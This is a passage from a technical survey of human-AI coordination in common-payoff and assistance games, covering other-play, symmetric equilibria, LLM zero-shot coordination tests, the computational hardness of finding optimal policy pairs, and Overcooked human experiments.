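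The modified File Deletion Game has a tie of the same kind. A can run all code while H plans to refuse every request, or A can always ask while H always approves. Both pairs earn 2. If A follows the second pair and H follows the first, A asks, H refuses, and they earn 0. Trembling hands help here, because if A sometimes asks by mistake, equally often about either kind of code, approving is worth 2 to H, so she should not plan to refuse. Trembling hands do not help with the levers, because after a match, repeating and switching are each the strict best reply to a partner who does the same.

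A tie-breaking rule fixes this. The rule ranks the policies that maximise the other-play objective, without using labels, and every designer picks the highest-ranked one. For example, a rule that favours policies with similar actions from round to round selects repeating. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free problem and is an equilibrium between designers. In their experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights scored up to 32 trained policies, and each designer kept the highest-scoring one. The chosen policies earned close to the most that strangers can earn.

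Treutlein and colleagues do not think that this solves the original problem, because designers who agree on the same random network have still made an arbitrary agreement, only earlier. Sometimes there is also no natural rule to follow. In a second game, the players can be told apart because one has an extra task. If they fail to match in the first round, the best plan is for one to switch levers and the other to stay, but nothing in the game makes either player the more natural one to switch. H and A always have different roles, so they can face this problem too. Treutlein and colleagues suggest allowing designers to share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

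More recent work has tested how much designers need to share. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained agents with other-play on Yokai, a cooperative game, using 22 versions of the code. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. With the other 11, separately trained agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This suggests that small differences in code do no harm, though all the versions came from one research team and the experiment covered only one game.

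Other-play also requires the designers to know the game's symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, avoid this by rewarding agents for acting randomly during training. They prove that if this reward is large enough, an idealised form of training always ends at the same policy pair, which treats equivalent actions alike. After training, the agents take their most probable actions. In one small game, matching on either of two actions scores 2, mismatching them scores −2, and a third action scores 1 whatever the partner does. When the reward for randomness was too small, some runs learned the first action and others the second, but above a threshold every run learned the third. The method worked extremely well in the card game Hanabi, but in Yokai, the amount of randomness needed to make all runs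 agree also made the agents play very badly.

### Is the best symmetric policy stable?

Strangers who follow the same rule give up some payoff, so we should check whether one of them could do better by departing from it. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, shows that when players have the same payoff and interchangeable roles, the best profile in which everyone uses the same policy, possibly a random one, is a Nash equilibrium. The paper studies voters who want the same outcome but have different information. If sincere voting produces good decisions, the best symmetric profile does at least as well, and no voter can improve on it by changing policy alone.

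*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) contains a short proof for two players. Let $M$ be the matrix of shared payoffs, which is symmetric because the roles are interchangeable, and let $x$ be the random policy that maximises $x^\top M x$. Take any other policy $y$ and let both players shift slightly towards it, to $(1-t)x + ty$. The value becomes

$$(1-t)^2\, x^\top M x + 2t(1-t)\, y^\top M x + t^2\, y^\top M y.$$

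At $t = 0$ the value changes at the rate $2(y^\top M x - x^\top M x)$. If this rate were positive, a small shift toward $y$ would raise the value, and $x$ would not be optimal. So $y^\top M x \le x^\top M x$, and if only one player switches to $y$, the payoff does not rise.

H and A cannot swap roles, but a similar argument covers relabellings. Suppose a pair maximises the other-play objective, with each player randomising over the relabellings of its policy. If H could gain by switching to another policy, she would gain just as much from any relabelling of that policy, because A's randomised policy is the same under every relabelling. She would then also gain by randomising over those relabellings, which contradicts the assumption that the pair maximises the objective. So other-play always ends at an equilibrium.

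*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* extends the result on interchangeable players to local optima, which are symmetric profiles that no small symmetric change can improve. This matters because training by small steps often finds only a local optimum. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and every interchangeable player shifts a tiny probability $t$ to that action. The chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to $t$, and the payoff then rises on average. The chance that two or more change is of order $t^2$, which is negligible by comparison when $t$ is small. The shift therefore raises the payoff, so the profile is not a local optimum.

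The theorem also holds if only some players are interchangeable, such as several copies of an assistant working for one person, or if none are, as with one H and one A. It doesn't guarantee that the local optimum is good, as the pair worth 3/4 in the File Deletion Game shows.

An equilibrium of this kind can still be unstable. For example, suppose two identical self-driving taxis can each serve one of two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best symmetric policy is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Against a partner that tosses a coin, either choice earns 1.5, so neither taxi can gain by changing its policy alone. But if one starts choosing home even slightly more often, the other earns more by choosing work, and they drift away from the symmetric policy.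 In a broad class of games, a local symmetric optimum is stable against such joint changes only if it is deterministic. In randomly generated games, the best symmetric profile that the search found involved randomizing in 36% to 60% of cases. The drift helps the taxis because it leads to a payoff of 2, but it requires repeated play, which strangers do not have.

### Language models as strangers

Other-play ignores labels, but real levers have labels, and people use them to coordinate. Language models can too, because they learn about a game from a written description. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do this. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. They earn 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which doesn't affect the payoff, or she can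 remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the payoff by 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. Using the light earns them 10 if they agree on what it means, but 0 on average if Bob has to guess. Players with no prior agreement should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees them 5.

Most of the models did not. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for the cat. It recognised that this was arbitrary but justified it as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean the dog and called that the natural convention. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that they were playing with copies of themselves, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from the light. The main tests used models from late 2025. Newer models gave mixed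 results, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Labels did help when they suggested only one convention. In another game, models that wrote their policies as computer code nearly always coordinated by matching letters to numbers in alphabetical order, and scored higher than an algorithm that ignores labels could have. But labels can also conflict with payoffs. In a lever game, one lever had a payoff of 1.01, slightly higher than the others, and a big red arrow pointed to a different lever. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. A player who follows payoff dominance and a player who follows Schelling's advice can fail to coordinate, even if both principles are good.

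Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a shared set of written principles for avoiding any convention that an equivalent one could replace. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall. In games where partners could have formed a convention during play, however, the same principles made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets agents use what they are both attending to at the moment as another source of common ground. All these methods still require the designers to agree on something in advance, but one agreement can cover many games.

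### Optimal pairs that ask nothing odd of H

A person can't run an algorithm to coordinate with a partner she has never met, so Emmons and colleagues choose between optimal policy pairs by how natural H's policy would be for her. They assume that H and A are unlikely to send each other coded messages through actions that have real consequences, and they define two conditions on H's policy.

The first concerns how H reads her observations. A interferes with her observations if it takes an action when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but given her more information. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. H observes naively if her policy is a best response to at least one policy for A that never interferes. For example, if a thermometer shows 37 degrees, she acts as if the temperature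 were 37 degrees and does not treat the number as a message from A.

The second condition is that H acts naively, meaning that whenever her choice cannot affect how the state of the world changes, she picks an action with the highest immediate payoff, given some belief about what A will do. In those cases, she doesn't accept a lower immediate payoff to tell A something. This rules out the code in which she picks one of two ordinary computers to signal whether she likes graphics chips.

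Observing naively is a weaker condition than being AI-unaware. In the version of the File Deletion Game where legacy code on version 2.0 has a payoff of −6, an AI-unaware human misses what a request reveals about the code, but a human who observes naively can use that information. Waiting, running the code and switching off have different effects, so A never interferes in this game, and H may respond to any of A's policies.

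The conditions can also leave A with a choice. In the earlier example where A removes incompatible software from a list, suppose every version is equally likely to be compatible. If A hid nothing, H would do equally well to install the newest version or the oldest, so both habits count as naive. If A knows H installs the newest, it only needs to hide the incompatible versions that are newer than the newest compatible one, but this can fail if H installs the oldest. If A hides every incompatible version, it succeeds with both habits, so A and H need no prior agreement.

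Sometimes no optimal pair meets the conditions. In the paperclip game, an H who slightly prefers staples has to give up some payoff to teach the robot. If we count her two items only as payoff and not as a change in the world, this violates the second condition. An analyst who insists on naive behaviour then has to give up the optimum and look for A's best response to that behaviour.

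## Can an optimal pair be found?

The File Deletion Game is small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, finding the best pair may take too long for any computer. Critics of the optimum can then object that real players will not reach a pair that nobody can compute. The strength of this objection depends on the game, because some common-payoff games are easy to solve and others are provably intractable. The difficulty depends more on what each player knows than on the size of the game.

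### Searching small games

The simplest method is to compute the value of every deterministic pair. If H has 2 actions, A has 3 and each has 20 possible observations, there are $2^{20} \times 3^{20}$ pairs, or about 3.7 quadrillion. However, it is enough to try each of H's policies, of which there are about a million, and compute A's best response to each. This requires computing about 63 million expected payoffs, which a computer can do easily. The work therefore grows exponentially with the number of observations of only one player, and one can choose which player that is. If H has only three possible observations, she has eight policies, and the search is short even if A has many possible observations. If both players have 100 possible observations, H alone has about $10^{30}$ policies, which is too many to try.

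A faster method is to alternate best responses, as Ranjit Nair and colleagues did in 2003 for teams that act over several steps. Switching to a best response never lowers the value. If players switch only when this raises the value, the process must stop, because there are finitely many deterministic pairs. But it may stop at an equilibrium that is not optimal.

Suppose that in the File Deletion Game, A starts out always waiting and H starts out approving only on version 1.0. If H changes first, H's best response is to approve only on version 2.0, which earns 1. A then does better by running legacy code immediately, and they reach 7/4. If A changes first, A's best response is to wait on legacy code and switch off on modern code, and they are stuck in the equilibrium worth 3/4.

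The usual remedy is to start from many different policies and keep the best result. Five of A's nine policies ask H about some kind of code, and three of these lead to 7/4, so restarts work well here. In a large game, though, one cannot tell whether a better pair exists.

Branch and bound can prove that no pair is better than the one it has found. Frans Oliehoek and colleagues developed an algorithm of this kind in 2010 for Bayesian games with identical payoffs. It fixes the players' choices step by step. After each choice, it computes an upper bound on the payoff the players can still reach, assuming that they will make all their remaining choices with full information. If the bound is below the value of a pair it has already found, it discards every pair that includes the choices fixed so far.

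In the File Deletion Game, the search can begin with A's action on legacy code. The upper bound on the payoff is 7/4 if A runs the code, 2 if A waits and 5/4 if A switches off. If A runs legacy code and waits on modern code, H can achieve 7/4 by approving only on version 2.0. This rules out switching off on legacy code, whatever the rest of the policy is. Waiting on legacy code has a bound above 7/4, so the search must examine it further. If A doesn't also wait on modern code, the bound falls to 3/4. If A does, H must choose without knowing the code type, and the bound falls to 3/4 if she approves on version 1.0 and 5/4 if she refuses. These bounds are all below 7/4, so the search ends after computing 11 bounds, compared with 36 pairs to check otherwise. In the worst case, however, the bounds exclude very little and the search takes exponential time.

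### Why one-shot games are hard

John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved in 1985 that the team decision problem with finitely many observations and actions is NP-complete, even for two members. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. If one of them has a polynomial-time algorithm, they all do, and P = NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

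*On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* (Chu and Halpern, 2001) gives a short proof of NP-completeness for games in which two players each move once. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause has three literals, for example "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", and at least one must be true.

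They turn the formula into a game. A random draw picks a clause and one of its three literals. H sees the clause and names one of its literals. A sees only the variable in the drawn literal and declares it true or false. H and A share a payoff of 3 if H names the drawn literal and A's declaration makes that literal true, and 0 otherwise.

A's policy assigns a truth value to every variable. H names the drawn literal a third of the time, so if she always names a literal that A's assignment makes true, the average payoff for the clause is 1. If A's assignment doesn't satisfy the clause, the payoff is 0. The value of the best pair, $V^*$, is therefore the largest share of clauses that any assignment can satisfy, and it equals 1 exactly if the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast method for finding $V^*$ would solve 3-SAT quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

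The difficulty comes from combining chance with private information. Chu and Halpern note that the problem is easy if there is no random draw, if there is only one player, or if both players know the state. It remains NP-complete even when each player's observation leaves at most three possible states.

Finding an optimal pair is also hard in the restricted form of an off-switch game. Suppose H sees the row of a table of zeros and ones, and A sees the column. Running the code earns 1 where the table has a one and loses a very large amount where it has a zero. Add one more row in which the code always loses that amount, so that A should never run the code without asking H. A then chooses the columns on which to wait, H chooses the rows on which to approve, and they earn most by choosing the largest block of ones. René Peeters proved in 2003 that finding this block is NP-hard, meaning at least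 as hard as the NP-complete problems.

Checking whether a pair is optimal is also hard. One can quickly check whether a policy pair is an equilibrium by computing each player's best response. If one could verify optimality as quickly, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, namely an optimal pair with value less than 1. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

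The best equilibrium of a common-payoff game is an optimal pair, so it is just as hard to find. Checking that a prediction holds in every equilibrium can also be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove that in general two-player games it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium uses a given action. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a Bayesian game has a deterministic equilibrium. This second problem does not arise with a common payoff, because a deterministic optimal pair always exists and is an equilibrium.

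### Settling for nearly optimal

If the best pair is too hard to find, a pair that earns 90% of $V^*$ might be good enough. Chu and Halpern say that essentially the same argument rules out any fixed percentage. If payoffs may be negative, we can show this by subtracting $1 - \frac{1}{2n}$ from every payoff, where $n$ is the number of clauses in the formula. The best pair is now worth $\frac{1}{2n}$ if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and at most $-\frac{1}{2n}$ if none does. A pair guaranteed to earn even 1% of the optimum whenever the optimum is positive would therefore reveal which case holds. But this argument depends on the choice of zero point. In the original game, if the best assignment satisfies all but one clause, a pair can still earn $1 - \frac1n$, which is very close to 1 for large $n$.

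Stronger results come from work in complexity theory on two-prover one-round games. In these games, a referee draws two questions from a known distribution and sends one to each of two players, called provers. The provers answer without communicating, and they win if the referee accepts their pair of answers. Every such game is a common-payoff Bayesian game in which the questions are observations, the answers are actions, and the payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so $V^*$ is the best winning probability. The earlier game with two random bits, in which ordinary players win at most three times out of four, is an example.

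The PCP theorem implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish games of this kind that the players can always win from those they can win at most some fixed fraction of the time. Ran Raz's parallel repetition theorem shows how to lower this fraction. If the referee asks many pairs of questions at once and requires every answer to be right, the players' chance of winning falls exponentially with the number of pairs, unless they can always win the original game. Together, these two theorems from the 1990s show that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed percentage of $V^*$, however small, in all common-payoff Bayesian games, even if no payoff is negative. The games in the proof need more actions as the percentage gets smaller.

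In a unique game, for any pair of questions, each answer by one player is compatible with exactly one answer by the other. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes an equivalent problem, in which the colour of each node in a network dictates the colours of its neighbours. The goal is to colour the network so that as many of these rules as possible are satisfied. For H and A, the nodes are observations and the colours are actions. If the players can win every time, a winning pair is easy to find, because one can guess the action for one observation and follow the rules from there. In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when even the best pair sometimes loses. Specifically, he conjectured that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, given enough possible answers, it is NP-hard to tell whether the best pair wins at least $1-\varepsilon$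 of the time or at most $\delta$.

OpenAI released an AI's proof of this conjecture on October 6, 2026. It follows that a team may have a convention that works 99% of the time, while no polynomial-time algorithm can be sure of finding one that works even 1% of the time, unless P = NP. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the proof in a survey of several hundred mathematical results, and Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Mathocalypse*.

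The proof also strengthens earlier results that assumed the conjecture. Suppose H and A have two actions each. For some pairs of observations they gain 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they don't, and for the other pairs it is the reverse. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds a pair worth at least 56% of $V^*$ in polynomial time. Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer showed in 2009 that, if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a threshold between 56% and 60%. Now that the conjecture is proved, their result depends only on P ≠ NP.

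Other lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Because Chu and Halpern's game is only about as large as its formula, the hypothesis implied that finding an optimal pair also takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so these bounds no longer have support. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the new algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of 3-SAT formulas exactly, in subexponential time and polynomial memory. Subexponential time can still be far longer than polynomial time, so optimal pairs have not become easy to find. The NP-hardness results did not use the hypothesis and still hold.

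One of the affected bounds concerns games in which the two players' observations are independent, as in the File Deletion Game. In 2014, Scott Aaronson, Russell Impagliazzo and Dana Moshkovitz showed that an algorithm can come within any fixed $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in such games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, in roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps for a game of size $n$. The algorithm draws a small random sample of H's observations and tries every way of acting on them. For each way, it computes A's best response as if H could receive only the sampled observations, and then H's best response to that policy. One of these attempts agrees with H's half of an optimal pair on the sample, and A's response in that attempt is nearly optimal because the sample averages are close to the true ones. The three also proved that no algorithm could be much faster if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were true.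 Since the hypothesis is false, a polynomial-time method may exist.

### Planning over many rounds

When H and A act repeatedly, a policy must specify an action for every possible history. With two possible observations per round, a player can face 2,046 different histories in ten rounds. If there are also two actions to choose from, each player has about $10^{616}$ deterministic policies.

The general model is the Dec-POMDP, in which several decision-makers share a payoff and each observes only part of the state. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that solving one is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may take exponential time even to check, and some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The hardness of general sequential games therefore doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that general algorithms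 for Dec-POMDPs take doubly exponential time.

Assistance games in the original CIRL form, where only H has private information, are much easier to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). An imaginary coordinator sees only what both players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives each player a prescription, a rule that maps the player's private information to an action, and the players just apply their rules. Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker, the team's problem becomes a POMDP.

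In CIRL, the players share all their information except $\theta$, so each round has four steps:

1. The coordinator holds a belief $b(\theta)$ based on the shared history.
2. It chooses an action $a^A$ for A and a rule $\delta$ for H, which assigns an action to every possible $\theta$.
3. H takes the action $a^H = \delta(\theta)$, and A takes $a^A$.
4. The coordinator sees $a^H$ and rules out every $\theta$ for which the rule prescribed something else:

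$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta') = a^H]}.$$

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a person, H, cooking with a robot. H wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both dishes contain bread and meat. H's first action reveals the dish if H follows the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", but not if the rule is "meat for either".

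The coordinator can do anything that a policy pair can do, because after any shared history H's policy depends only on $\theta$ and is therefore a rule $\delta$. The coordinator has to track only the state of the world $s$ and $\theta$, which gives $|\mathcal{S}| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include everything each player has privately observed so far, which grows with every round. The reduction also implies that A needs no memory beyond its current belief about $\theta$, because A sees everything the coordinator sees.

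The important condition is that private information stops growing, which can also happen in other ways. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), a review of the field, lists versions of the method for teams that share information after a delay or at regular intervals. For example, if every ten rounds H and A exchanged everything they had seen, neither would ever have more than ten rounds of private history.

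The number of choices open to the coordinator is still a problem. In each round, it can give H any of $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules and A any of $|\mathcal{A}^A|$ actions. In the kitchen, each player can add one of three ingredients or do nothing, so the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options per round with two recipes and about 4.2 million with ten.

Malik and colleagues remove H's rules from the search. Planning works backwards from the last round, so at each point the algorithm already has A's possible plans for the rest of the game. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a^A$ and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action that H might take. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$ be what the players will earn if A follows $\sigma$. H knows $\theta$ and everything that A knows, so she can work out what each of her actions is worth:

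$$Q(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

Here $T$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$. She takes the best action, so the value of the plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma),$$

where $R$ is the immediate payoff and $\gamma$ is the weight on future payoffs. The maximum replaces the search over rules, and in each round only A's four actions remain as options. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal, and that each planning step gets cheaper by a factor of the order of $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$. In their experiments, exact methods became several orders of magnitude faster. In the larger games they could now solve, the optimal H gave up some immediate payoff to teach the robot what she wanted.

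The shortcut fails in the File Deletion Game because H cannot calculate the value of approving without knowing the code type. Even in CIRL, the number of plans grows quickly. Before the algorithm discards inferior plans, the kitchen example has 4 with one round left, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 with two, and about 4.4 trillion with three. For longer games, Malik and colleagues adapt approximate methods that keep only the plans that do best at a sample of beliefs.

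The formula can also model an H who makes mistakes instead of a perfectly rational one. It then replaces the maximum with an average over H's actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one given its $Q$-value. This yields the best plan for an A that moves first, as in a leader-follower game, and faces an H who responds imperfectly. That plan and H's responses no longer form an optimal pair.

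When both players have private information, experiments confirm that the amount of it affects how hard a game is to solve more than the game's size does. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2023) studies teams whose members face an opponent and cannot communicate during play. If the opponent's policy is fixed, the team's task is to find an optimal policy pair. The paper's method represents the team's options as a network of the joint situations its members might be in. In one poker game with 775,148 possible endings but few possible private hands, the method came very close to a solution in 25 seconds. In another, with only 17,160 endings but twelve different cards, it ran out of memory at 60 gigabytes. An older method based on integer programming solved the second game in under two seconds but did not finish the first in six hours. A hard class of games can therefore contain many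 that some algorithm solves quickly.

### Learning a good pair

H and A might also approach the optimum through practice. In the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, they play $T$ rounds. In each round, H sees her current preference $\theta_t$ and acts. A sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both receive a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. The preferences may change from round to round in any way, as long as the sequence is fixed in advance. Assistance regret is the players' shortfall from a fraction $\alpha$ of the best fixed pair's total:

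$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^A} \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi^H, \pi^A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi^H_t, \pi^A_t; \theta_t).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero, and in the long run the players earn at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best pair's payoff.

With $N$ preferences, $M_H$ actions for H and $M_A$ for A, there are $M_H^N \times M_A^{M_H}$ pairs, too many to try. But once A's policy is fixed, H can choose the best action for each preference separately, since she knows her preference and can predict A's response. So it is enough to choose A's policy, which is a set $S$ of action pairs with one response for each of H's actions. For any given preference, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues value this set at the reward of its best action pair, since H will choose that one. This value is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns: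 adding a pair to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. Suppose H wants one of six files, all equally likely, and has two buttons. In response to each button, A can fetch a folder with files 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 2 to 5. The first folder adds three files if A fetches nothing else, but only file 1 if the other button already brings files 2 to 5.

A greedy method does fairly well on such problems. Here it would assign the largest folder to one button and either of the others to the second, covering five of the six files. Fetching files 1 to 3 and 4 to 6 would cover all six. In general, suppose H has $k$ buttons that serve only as signals. At each step, the best $k$ responses together would close the whole gap between the current result and the optimum, so the greedy choice closes at least $1/k$ of it. After $k$ choices, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the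 optimum, which is less than $1/e$, so the method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum. When H's actions also affect the reward directly, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach the same percentage by solving a smoothed version of the problem and randomly rounding the solution.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee more. In the example with files, finding A's best policy amounts to choosing a limited number of sets that together cover as much as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to do better than $1 - 1/e$ on this problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend the limit to learning, assuming that RP ≠ NP. RP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with errors in only one direction. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and they need it because learning algorithms may make random choices.

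The players must also coordinate while they learn. In the proposed method, H computes a good pair from the preferences she has had so far and plays her half of it. A runs a separate learning algorithm for each of H's actions and needs to know only its own options and the rewards. H's computed pair changes about $\sqrt{T}$ times, and each change forces A to adapt. An algorithm that has to follow $p$ changes loses about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which gives

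$$\sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}.$$

If H and A agree beforehand on a code, H can announce each new policy through a short sequence of actions, and regret falls to about $\sqrt{T}$. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is the best possible dependence on $T$. Making the average shortfall ten times smaller then takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with about 10,000 times as many without the code. Whether players can match the $\sqrt{T}$ rate without a prior agreement is an open question.

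The guarantee fails if an adversary can choose H's next preference after watching the players. Suppose there are three preferences, H has two signals, and A earns 1 by guessing the preference. Because H and A randomise separately, there is always some preference that A guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2. An adversary who picks that preference each round holds the players to at most 1/2 per round. A fixed policy pair could have averaged at least 2/3 by ignoring the rarest preference, so regret grows by at least 1/6 per round.

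All of this depends on A having no private information. If A's response also depends on something H can't see, H no longer knows what her action will lead to, and the value of A's policy is no longer a sum of separate maxima. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave this case to future work. If both players have private information and neither sees the other's action, any two-prover game can be written as a game of this kind, so no efficient method can guarantee 63% or any other fixed percentage of the optimal value unless P = NP.

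### What would settle the dispute in practice

Hardness proofs concern the worst cases, and nobody has shown that the tasks people do with AI assistants resemble those cases. Chu and Halpern point out that researchers often solve NP-complete problems in practice. The proofs would still apply to a more capable AI, but it might rarely face the kind of games they describe.

One can test this without computing $V^*$, because $V^*$ always lies between two bounds that are easier to compute. The value of any policy pair found by search or training is a lower bound, and the value with pooled information is an upper bound. In the File Deletion Game these are 7/4 and 2. Researchers could compute both bounds for games modelled on real tasks, with realistic numbers of observations on each side. If the bounds are close, the players can come close to the optimum, and $V^*$ is a usable standard for their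 performance. If they are far apart, branch and bound or semidefinite programming may lower the upper bound.

Researchers would also have to train many pairs separately on the same game to judge how well the optimum predicts what trained pairs do. If almost all of them end near the upper bound and treat H's decision the same way, it matters little that the optimum is hard to find in theory. If they stop at different values, as the alternating players did at 7/4 and 3/4, an analyst has to study the equilibria that training reaches. Researchers would need to compare the pairs' behavior as well as their values, since two pairs can reach almost the same value and still differ in whether A asks H first.

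## Do people play their half of an optimal pair?

A's half of an optimal pair earns $V^*$ only if H plays the other half. Suppose that A follows its half, $\pi^A_*$, but H follows some other policy $\pi^H$. Then

$$V(\pi^H, \pi^A_*) \;\le\; \max_{\pi^A} V(\pi^H, \pi^A) \;\le\; V^*.$$

The middle term is the value of A's best response to H's actual policy. By definition it is at least as large as the left term, so no experiment can show that A's half of the optimal pair beats a best response to what people actually do. But designers have only an estimate of what people do, and a best response to a wrong estimate may earn less than $\pi^A_*$. People may also change their behaviour as they get to know an assistant. Experiments can measure how much these two problems matter.

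The original File Deletion Game would be a poor test of whether people play their half of an optimal pair, because an AI-unaware human and a perfectly coordinated one both approve only on version 2.0.

### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players move cooks around a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it, and each delivery earns both players the same reward. Both can see the whole kitchen, so the game tests coordination but not the use of private information.

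Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, had 73 people play 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. All six agents had trained only with other AI agents. For the most successful one, the researchers first trained a population of agents in randomly generated kitchens, each playing with copies of itself, and kept both unfinished and final versions. They then trained a new agent to work with the whole population and to predict what would happen next in the kitchen. This agent scored significantly higher with people than the other five, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Unlike the new agent, four of the other five had trained in the test kitchens.

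This result supports preparing for unknown partners. It doesn't show whether such preparation beats using a fitted model of people, because none of the six agents had one. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result. It trains agents in versions of a game with some states blocked off, which exposes them to many suboptimal partners, and reports that they also work well with people.

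An agent can also infer its partner's strategy during play and adapt to it, as *TALENTS* does. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment in which 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3 for good performance, according to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), so they had some stake in the score. The researchers also slowed the agents down to human speed. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with the other two agents (p = .003 for the overall effect of agent type). One of these two had been trained as a best response to a population of partners, and people also trusted it less than TALENTS. In theory, an exact best response to a mixed population would already infer which partner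 it has, so the result suggests that ordinary training only approximates one.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) began this line of research. One of the agents it tested came close to playing its half of an optimal pair. The agent computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step of its own part, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. It did very well with a copy of itself and much worse with a simulated human, partly because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as possible, and people are much slower.

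Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a kitchen where H stands near the plates and a finished soup, and A faces a pot that needs another onion. In the best plan, H turns round to fetch the onion and A delivers the soup, because each is better placed for its job. But H will probably reach for a plate. If A sticks to the plan and goes for a plate too, nobody fills the pot.

They then tested three other agents with 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one agent. The first agent had trained with copies of itself and the second with a population of agents. The third had trained with a model that imitated people, based on about eight recorded games per kitchen. The third agent beat the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than both (p = .01 against the first, p < .01 against the second).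 This supports using a best response to a fitted model, even a crude one. But a wrong model can do harm, as when a planner that relied on the imitation model got stuck in loops with a slightly different simulated human.

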